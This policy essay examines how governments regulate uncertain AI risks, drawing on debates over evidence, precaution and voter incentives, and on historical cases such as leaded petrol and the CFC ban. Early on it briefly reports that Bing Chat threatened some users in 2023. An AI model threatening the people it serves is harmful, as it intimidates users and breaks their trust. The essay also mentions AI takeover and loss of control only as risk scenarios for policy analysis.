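A legislature that insists on proof of harm before it acts will be late to act on any harm that hasn't happened yet. This is the central point in Casper and colleagues' case against one use of the phrase "evidence-based policy". Their examples include Governor Newsom, who asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and the members of Congress who had urged him to reject the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

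Casper and colleagues regard evidence as indispensable but argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and many work for or take money from the companies that regulation would affect. A government that waits for this evidence to accumulate will systematically overlook some dangers.

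Their proposed remedy depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process regulation* limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that scientific ignorance can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require disclosure at once, because disclosure reduces that ignorance.

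Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, such as registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine and Britain only one, by setting up its AI Security Institute. Burnham's proposed compact includes two of the others, incident reporting and independent checks.

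Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures on the list. A more serious worry is that paperwork alone doesn't stop a dangerous project. They expect documentation to change behaviour because courts and the public could compare one company's precautions with another's. That may work for a company that fears lawsuits, but to prevent a sudden catastrophe, somebody in government would still have to read the reports and use a power to stop the project in time.

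### The objection from unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that small AI incidents foreshadow large ones, object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction by AI is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles it. Another is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the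 median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Checking the forecasters' past results wouldn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger as ten thousand times more likely than it is. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

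Their conclusion is partly moral. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough justification. They give the example of restrictions on openly released AI models, which would impose a sacrifice on many people and companies to guard against a speculative danger.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that governments have long acted on dangers they could only roughly estimate, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He adds that many existing laws would have to go if the state could never limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

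Tokson also defends putting numbers on the risk, but less convincingly. He suggests using history to estimate separately the chances that people will build superhuman AI, that it will have goals at odds with ours, and that it will then wipe us out, and multiplying the results. But if each chance could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

Physicists faced a similar problem before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into a small, dense sphere. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely, but according to Parson, the laboratory's risk assessors gave upper limits for the annual probability that ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. The laboratory went ahead.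 People in charge of dangerous technology have to decide whether to proceed even when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten million.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't follow that governments should wait, and that isn't their view now. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls advanced AI transformative and favours a broad portfolio of defences, with resilience at its centre. The case for that portfolio, or for the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues want, doesn't depend on an agreed probability of extinction. The objection is strongest against costly restrictions.

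If officials promise early action but have no agreed estimate of the danger, they also have no agreed point at which they must act. They can keep postponing action without openly breaking their word, which bears on whether anyone should trust the promise.

### Deciding without a number

The law already has a rule for such cases, the precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with the 1998 Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) calls the weakest versions quite sensible.

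The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right that this duty exists, that is poor evidence that governments will carry it out.

Sunstein's own proposal for the worst dangers, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, draws on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. The first either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. Gardiner, following John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where the probabilities are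 unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and the chooser cares little about the gains given up. He also requires the threat to be realistic.

Sunstein thinks the condition about gains rarely holds in practice. He argues that eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to health, safety and income. Maximin can be absurd when applied without judgement, because it would ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits if it might instead bring a net loss of $10 million. He therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. By that test, a cheap safeguard against a mass-casualty attack is easy to defend, but a permanent ban on frontier models would need a much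 stronger argument.

Precautions can also create dangers. Wiener warned in his review of Posner that trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that were more likely to hit us. He also noted that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers less likely ones, so a government that took all of them seriously could never set priorities.

Kolt turns this kind of reasoning into advice for lawmakers about "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. He proposes that AI regulation should openly aim to anticipate large-scale harm. Because nobody knows which disaster will come, governments should use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together and can expand quickly, and should keep testing new ones. They should also give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs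 and benefits. The American law against intimate deepfakes, by contrast, describes one known wrong and sets penalties for it. A legislature could become very good at writing such laws without learning anything about managing a range of strategies against unknown disasters.

### The causes that both jobs share

A city with slow fire engines may have excellent building inspectors, but if the engines are slow because the city is bankrupt, it can't pay the inspectors either. The argument that precaution and reaction are separate problems has to rule out shared causes like this, and the best sources supporting it describe several.

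Industry resistance is an obstacle to action on both present and future harms. According to Casper and colleagues, companies demanded more evidence to delay action on tobacco, which was already killing people, and on climate change when much of the damage was still a forecast. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". People have made the same demand about present and future AI harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford on geopolitics and technology, said there was no massive evidence of AI discrimination, and opponents of SB 1047 similarly said there was little evidence of mass casualties.

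Politicians' short time horizons also slow action on both present and future harms. They matter more for distant dangers, but they also weaken the case for building an agency that will take years to show results against present harms. A shortage of technical staff would slow inspections of both hiring algorithms and frontier models.

The argument that precaution is a different problem from reaction holds only if the differences between them outweigh these shared causes. The best evidence would be many governments that were slow on known harms but acted early on uncertain ones.

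## Why governments are slow, and which causes carry over

Five causes account for much of the delay in regulation: long procedures, the burden of proving harm, organised opposition, a shortage of expert staff, and voters who do little to reward prevention. Any of them could also slow a government's response to a future AI risk. But a cause supports the track-record argument only if it affects some governments more than others. If voters everywhere ignored prevention, we would have reason to doubt every government's promise to act early, and Britain's delay on deepfakes would be no extra reason to doubt Britain's.

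### Procedure

Some of the best measurements of government delay come from American workplace safety, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes the national rules, called standards. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took seven years and nine months on average. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

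That average understates OSHA's delays because it covers only the standards that OSHA finished. When GAO reported, OSHA was still working on a silica dust standard it had started in 1997. According to 2012 testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, federal investigators had asked OSHA nearly six years earlier for a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Two years after that request, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Three years later, OSHA still had no rule when iron dust killed five more workers in Gallatin.

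OSHA has to publish a proposed standard, take public comments, hold a hearing if someone requests one, and send the draft to the White House budget office for review. Congress and presidents have added most of the other steps since 1980. The average time to issue a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

Deadlines seem to help. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in 55 months on average. The other 49 took about 100 months on average. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine and may have picked hazards that already had political support.

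An agency would have to follow much the same steps for a future danger as for a present one, so this cause would slow action on both about equally. But the same delay could do more damage with AI because the technology changes quickly. If an AI standard took the average time and came out in December 2026, officials would have begun work on it in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs.

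But these rule-making steps bind only agencies, and Congress wrote the deepfake law itself, so they explain none of the seven years Congress took to act. They would slow a rule on frontier models only if Congress assigned an agency to write it.

Speed also varies widely within one government. OSHA takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to approve a rule and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). Environmental officials told GAO that they are helped by the Clean Air Act, which requires them to set standards for certain pollutants and review them regularly. No law requires OSHA to review its standards, and most of those it adopted from industry bodies in its first years have never changed.

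### The burden of proof

OSHA can bypass its ordinary procedure and issue an emergency temporary standard when workers face an urgent hazard, but by 2012 it had not done so since 1983. GAO found that the agency had trouble assembling the evidence the law requires. Ordinary standards need strong evidence too, and the trade publication Construction Dive notes that OSHA has to meet a stricter legal test than other agencies. Courts ruled twice against its first standards for benzene, which causes cancer.

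This cause is stronger for risks that have not yet caused harm. OSHA could at least study workers who had already fallen ill, but a regulator who had to meet the same test for self-improving AI would have no injuries to present in court.

Disagreement about the odds of a disaster can also weaken political support for preventing it. *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* (Baker, Hollifield and Osambela, 2018) models a democracy in which groups disagree about how likely an economic disaster is. In the model, disagreement cuts demand for costly preventive policies by as much as 40%. Support jumps when a disaster comes, so the government might adopt such a policy only afterwards. The 40% figure doesn't transfer to AI, because most of the fall comes from people buying private insurance as a substitute for public policy, and nobody can insure against losing control of AI. A jump in support after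 an AI disaster is easier to imagine.

A government's demand for proof is poor support for the argument that slowness on present AI harms predicts slowness on future ones. Lawmakers choose how much evidence a regulator needs, and they can choose differently for each danger. An observer can read the relevant law to find out whether it requires too much evidence before a regulator can act on frontier models. The record on deepfakes is little help here, because the existence of that harm was never seriously in doubt.

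### Organised opposition

The companies that a safety rule would burden are usually better organised than the people it would protect, and can afford lobbyists and lawyers. Business groups fought OSHA's ergonomics standard, which was meant to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. OSHA completed it anyway, but Congress cancelled it by joint resolution. In *Why OSHA Can't Regulate*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, blames the agency's condition on 30 years of constant attacks.

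The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed OSHA's delays mainly on added procedures, changing priorities and strict judges. But opponents can use hearings and lawsuits to stall, so it's hard to say how much of the delay came from them.

Opposition to precautionary rules is probably at least as strong as opposition to rules that respond to past harm. A company can calculate what a testing requirement would cost it, whether or not the danger is real, and there are no victims yet to argue for the requirement. The one political advantage of acting early is that an industry can't lobby before it exists, but that opportunity has mostly passed for frontier AI, as the opposition to SB 1047 showed.

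The same companies can also be involved in both kinds of harm. The developer of Grok, the tool behind Britain's deepfake scandal, also trains frontier models. If a government was slow on deepfakes because it feared confronting large AI companies, the same fear could well stop it from restricting their most capable systems. Worries about free speech would be much less likely to carry over.

### Staff and expertise

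OSHA is responsible for more than 8 million worksites in nearly every industry, and it typically assigns a team of at least five people to each new standard. Officials told GAO that when the agency made one standard its priority, work on several others suffered. Mine regulators have an easier job because their inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so they know the hazards first-hand, and a federal research group studies mine safety for them. OSHA's staff have to arrange time-consuming site visits to learn the same things.

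Frontier AI is more like mining in this respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a fairly small team could inspect them all. But mine inspectors learn from existing hazards, while officials trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster have to hire and keep specialists before anything has gone wrong.

*Why Are Pandemics Ideological?* (Clark and Patty, 2020) explains why a government might let its expertise decline. Civil servants often build expertise only if elected politicians let them make some policy decisions. In the paper's model, a government that wants a particular policy may adopt it even though it will lose expertise as a result. The government gets its policy now, but the lost expertise does harm only if a disaster comes later. Until then, an outsider could easily miss the loss.

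A staff shortage is therefore somewhat worse for harms that haven't happened yet. The track-record argument also relies on differences between governments, and some have many more technical experts than others. But experts in one office don't necessarily help another. Britain set up its AI Security Institute to test advanced models, yet its ministers still left the deepfake offence unenforced for months.

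### What voters reward

Politicians have little reason to spend money on prevention if it never wins them votes. The best-known test of this is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which examined whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster and on preparedness before one. Relief included compensating farmers for ruined crops, while preparedness included flood control and training for firefighters.

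Healy and Malhotra assembled data on almost all of the roughly 3,100 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they had the election results, federal spending there in the three years before each election, and the damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Counties differ in too many ways for a simple comparison, so Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county over time. They also controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given election, such as economic growth, and for disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. This gave them a fairly clean test of whether the president's party did better than expected where spending had gone up.

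Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, which they calculated as about $27,000 in relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

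Healy and Malhotra then estimated what this imbalance costs the public. Counties that received more preparedness money suffered less damage in the following years. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one four-year election cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and the government could have invested the money elsewhere, so Healy and Malhotra valued each cycle's saving at about a third less than the one before. They estimated that each dollar spent was worth about $15 in total.

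The $15 is an average over the projects that governments chose. If officials start with the most urgent work, the next dollar will save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. The figure also comes from floods and storms, which recur often enough for researchers to measure the savings, something they can't do for a disaster that has never happened.

Voters reward some kinds of disaster relief but not others, so the usual summary that they reward a cure and ignore prevention is too simple. Healy and Malhotra compared relief paid directly to individuals with relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris, and found that only the direct payments won votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little for the data to show whether voters would reward that too.

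They found little support for several other explanations of why voters fail to reward preparedness. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than the rest, so the reason doesn't seem to be that a later president gets the credit. Very large projects did no better either, which suggests that voters aren't just overlooking smaller ones. Voters also didn't respond more strongly to money that arrived in the last year before an election.

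The result about direct payments matters for AI because a deepfake law doesn't give voters money. If voters don't reward even debris removal after a storm, politicians may gain few votes by regulating after harm occurs, and the electoral advantage of reacting over taking precautions may be smaller than it looks. Applying a finding about disaster spending to criminal law is a stretch, but the common assumption that voters reward any government that reacts is also a stretch.

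A memorable disaster can change what voters want, at least for a while. In January 2005, experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents told pollsters in late 2006 that repairing the flood defences should be one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the two polls asked different questions, which probably accounts for part of the drop. The United States also spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 2001, perhaps too heavily, so voters and politicians don't neglect every kind of prevention.

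Malhotra later applied the finding to pandemics, arguing in Good Authority that the United States was poorly equipped for one largely because politicians get little or no benefit from being ready.

### Evidence that voters do want prevention

Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted, which isn't always a good guide to what they want. Later researchers asked people directly and found much more support for preparedness.

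Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide a hypothetical $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does. Respondents who first read that more preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average among those who hadn't read this. This suggests that the public is reluctant partly because people don't know how well prevention works, though learning this one fact had only a small effect.

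In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage and varied its price. Support averaged about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and was nearly five points higher when it cost $2 million. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to the price.

Bechtel and Mannino also found that more patient people were keener on preparedness, but people who had been through a disaster were no keener than anyone else. This is a reason to be cautious about hoping that early AI accidents will teach the public to demand precaution, although a disaster that the whole country watches may have effects that wouldn't show up in a comparison between individuals.

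Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. They told members of the public what their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. On average, people wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief. Legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the work for policymakers, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

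*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra. It reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Gilens and his colleagues then tried to change these opinions by showing people arguments for the other side. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first fell from 0.80 to 0.72, and support for putting relief first fell by nearly as much, from 0.61 to 0.55.

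People can easily tell a pollster they favour prevention, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others. They suspect that preparedness spending wins presidents no votes because few people hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that was in the news. Ballot measures avoid this problem because they state exactly what voters are deciding.

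Short has since told officials that they are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on prevention. But in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he set three conditions: the spending must not be wasteful, the project must have support from both parties, and officials must explain why it is needed.

Both sets of findings can be right, because many Americans may want prevention without knowing which president paid for it. Healy and Malhotra's result would then still fairly describe the incentive presidents face, but the cause would be voters' poor information rather than their indifference, and a government can do something about poor information.

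The incentive is probably weaker for kinds of disaster that have not happened yet. Everyone in these surveys already knew that storms and epidemics happen. Public demand for AI regulation, which was strong in the United States by September 2026, may partly make up for this, but politicians still can't easily claim credit for preventing a disaster.

### Why rational voters might punish prevention

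*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on voters being forgetful or badly informed. In its formal model of elections, completely rational voters are certain that the government spends less on preventing disasters than would be good for them, but they re-elect it at very high rates and would punish a government that spent more.

The model works because voters don't know politicians' motives. Imagine a mayor who asks for a large sum to strengthen the town's flood wall. She may know that the wall is weak, or she may want to give the contract to a friend. A corrupt mayor has a reason to ask for a large sum even if the wall is sound, so the request is a sign of possible corruption. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs therefore ask for less than the town needs. Large requests then come mostly from corrupt mayors, which makes them look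 even more suspicious.

This has happened outside the model, in a small Oklahoma town whose mayor asked for disaster prevention money, offered few details about how he would use it, and embezzled $4 million. The political scientist Talbot Andrews describes the case in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, which also covers an experiment Andrews ran with colleagues. Students played a game for real money in which "citizens" could pay to prevent a disaster. Only the "leader" knew what prevention cost, and could exaggerate it. When leaders could profit from exaggerating, citizens trusted them less and paid less.

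The experiment shows that people can be suspicious in the way Gailmard and Patty assume, but it doesn't show that suspicion decides elections. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues are evidence that it doesn't, because respondents found several other reasons to prefer relief more convincing than the risk of misspent money.

Suspicion seems more likely to matter with AI, because critics already suspect that rules on future systems serve the companies that ask for them. A minister who proposes strict licences for frontier models faces the same suspicion as the mayor with the flood wall, whereas one who proposes a law against deepfakes can point to the victims. Gailmard and Patty's mechanism therefore discourages precaution much more than reaction. It could hold back even an honest and competent government, and no one could predict this from that government's record on deepfakes.

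### How much one government's slowness reveals

An example with invented numbers shows how these causes affect the track-record argument. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments are capable, meaning they have the staff and organisation to carry out their plans, and that 60% of the capable governments and 20% of the others will act early on a future AI risk. The capable ones often fail too, because weak electoral rewards and demands for proof hold them back. Thirty capable governments and 10 others will act early, so an observer who knows nothing else about a government should give it a 40% chance of doing so.

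Now suppose the observer learns that this government was slow on known harms. If 50% of capable governments and 90% of the others are slow, that leaves 25 capable governments and 45 others. Fifteen of the 25 and 9 of the 45 will act early. That is 24 out of 70, so the observer should lower the estimate from 40% to about 34%.

The estimate falls further if capable governments are rarely slow, and hardly at all if they usually are:

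| Share of capable governments that are slow on known harms | Slow governments out of 100 | Slow governments that will act early | Chance of early action, given slowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 50% | 70 | 24 | 34% |
| 80% | 85 | 33 | 39% |

The calculation assumes that, among equally capable governments, those that were slow on present harms are just as likely to act early on future ones as those that were quick. But slowness would be a worse sign than the table indicates if the same companies successfully lobbied against both deepfake laws and safety tests. It might even be a good sign if a government was slow on deepfakes because it had moved its few experts to work on frontier models.

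Slowness is weak evidence when nearly every government is slow, because it barely distinguishes capable governments from the rest. Promptness is then stronger evidence. In the example where half of capable governments are slow, learning that a government was quick raises its chance of acting early from 40% to 53%, while learning that it was slow lowers that chance only to 34%.

Judging a slow government therefore requires knowing how quickly others dealt with the same harm. The Transportation Department answers to the same Congress as OSHA but takes half as long or less to make rules, which suggests that OSHA's average of 93 months is longer than careful rule-making normally takes.

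## What governments have done about uncertain dangers in the past

The American record doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a government slow to act on known harms, such as those from cigarettes and leaded petrol, will also ignore uncertain dangers. The US government took half a century to limit lead in petrol, but it banned most aerosol sprays that threatened the ozone layer four years after scientists first described the danger.

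### One hundred risks chosen at random

Cochrane and the Financial Times columnist both picked historical cases that suited their arguments. To avoid this kind of selection, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) chose their cases at random in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They combined lists of risks from the research literature into a single list of 2,878 distinct dangers, ranging from toxic chemicals to police work. They then drew 100 and looked up the American and European rules on each for every year from 1970 to 2004.

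Each risk scored +1 for a year in which the European rules were stricter, −1 for a year in which the American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Two researchers scored every risk separately, settled their differences, and recorded how confident they were. The scores also reflect how early each region acted, because the region that regulates first counts as stricter every year until the other catches up. If the United States had restricted a chemical in 1975 and Europe had matched it in 1985, the chemical would have scored −1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of about −0.29.

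Over all the risks and years, the average score was 0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to the judgements they trusted most, and −0.02 when they didn't. Neither figure is statistically different from zero. The individual risks followed many different patterns:

| Strictness of the rules, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
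| Shifted towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shifted towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or followed another pattern | 12 |

The researchers found no information about rules in either place for 12 of the 33 equal cases. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, a shift equivalent to 3 to 6% of the risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Both scorers saw this trend, but their average scores differed by about 0.1, more than Europe's lead in 2004.

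Hammitt and colleagues concluded that the United States and Europe are each cautious about particular risks rather than in general. Wiener (2014), in *Risk Policy*, thinks that memorable crises do much to explain which risks those are. After mad cow disease spread in Britain, the United States turned away many blood donors who might have caught the human form in Europe. It lost 6 to 8% of its blood supply as a result, though it had hardly any cases of the disease.

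### Vogel's rival reading

In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, writes that American rules were usually more cautious than European ones from 1960 to 1990, on matters such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. Since then, he says, Europe has generally been stricter. It has banned hormones in beef, restricted genetically modified crops and adopted a comprehensive law on chemical safety.

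Vogel gives three reasons for the change. First, Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did. Second, environmental regulation became a partisan issue in Washington, even though two Republican presidents, Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, had expanded it. Conservative politicians in Europe often still supported it. Third, American courts and officials increasingly demanded formal proof of risk, to avoid regulating harmless things. Europeans were more afraid of missing a real danger, after several recent scandals that they blamed on weak rules.

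Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that Vogel generalised from well-known examples. Only five of the 100 risks in their sample went from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Vogel had said he was interested only in important health and safety risks that businesses cause, so they also checked the roughly 80 risks that businesses cause, directly or indirectly, and the same five cases made up 6% of those. Vogel left out the rules on blood donors on the grounds that business didn't cause the problem. They object that farms, feed makers and blood banks are all businesses.

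Wiener and colleagues are right about how often the United States and Europe traded places as the stricter regulator, but their sample is less useful for judging whether this happened with the risks that matter most, because it gives a minor recreational hazard as much weight as climate change. They answer that tobacco and fine particles in the air are among the deadliest risks that either side of the debate studied, and that the United States has been stricter about both since 1990. They concede that Europe has been stricter about climate change.

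Neither account can show whether one government is consistent. The scores are relative, so two governments that were equally late on everything would score zero every year. Lobbying or short-sighted voters could slow both regions without affecting the results. Hammitt and colleagues also scored the laws as written, ignoring enforcement. They couldn't establish when evidence about each risk had emerged, so they couldn't say whether a government acted before or after there was proof of harm, which is the distinction that matters for Burnham's promise.

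The study is evidence against one version of the track-record argument, in which each government applies the same level of caution to every risk. If that were true, one region should have been more cautious than the others about most risks. But testing whether slowness on known harms goes with neglect of uncertain ones requires comparing how the same government handled both.

### Lead, asbestos and tobacco

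American refiners put lead in about 90% of petrol between 1930 and 1976, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and public-health experts objected as soon as General Motors began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s. Kovarik recounts that the company and its partner, Standard Oil, dismissed the warnings. In October 1924, two dozen workers at a refinery in New Jersey came down with severe lead poisoning.

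Many experts repeated warnings about leaded petrol at a one-day federal hearing in 1925, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Nobody disputed that concentrated lead had poisoned workers, but there was little evidence yet about people who only breathed exhaust fumes. A committee of scientists studying the question for the government cautioned that prolonged use might still harm the public, and sales continued. For decades the industry's chosen spokesman, Robert Kehoe, defended the product against critics such as the geochemist Clair Patterson. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) notes that removing lead from petrol took 60 years, compared with two years to introduce it.

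The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finally set limits in November 1973, when it ordered refineries to reduce the average lead content of petrol to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978 (EPA, 1973). The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued and lost in 1976. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, counts the ruling as a landmark for precaution in American law. In March 1985 the agency cut the limit for leaded petrol by a further 90%. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, reports the agency's prediction that the new standard would spare 172,000 children from ill effects in 1986 alone. The same limit ten years earlier would presumably have spared far more.

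Wiener lists lead among the risks on which the United States was more cautious than Europe in the 1970s and 1980s. European governments agreed on a general phase-out only in 1998. A very slow government can therefore still look cautious when compared with its neighbours.

Governments were also slow to act on asbestos. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers, and by the 1960s American researchers had shown that it was killing insulation workers in large numbers. The EPA ordered a phase-out of nearly all asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the agency hadn't shown that its remedy was the least burdensome. The EPA did not ban the last type still in use until 2024, and asbestos still kills many thousands of Americans a year.

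Congress was the main obstacle to regulating tobacco. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking was a cause of the disease. Congress responded the next year by requiring a mild warning on cigarette packets. Cigarette companies and politicians from tobacco-growing states delayed stronger measures, and the Food and Drug Administration gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009. By then smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

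### The ban on aerosol sprays

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled many hairsprays and deodorants, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage crops. At the time, nobody had measured any such loss or identified anyone it had injured.

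The government hesitated at first. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a federal task force put off the decision in June 1975 until the National Academy of Sciences had reported, and in July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's request for a ban because it thought the evidence insufficient. Meanwhile, Oregon banned CFC sprays, and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, gave up CFCs voluntarily. SC Johnson, as the firm is now called, says an industry executive told it to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion".

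The Academy reported in September 1976 that the theory was sound, but advised the government to postpone regulation. The FDA and the EPA proposed a phase-out the following month anyway. They issued the final rules with the safety commission in March 1978, and manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October. The ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95%, and the country's total consumption of CFCs by nearly half, according to the Federal Register (1993).

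The ban was also cheap. When the agencies proposed the timetable in 1977, the EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years. But the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in the same announcement that consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers. Many companies had switched from CFCs before the ban began, as EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) noted.

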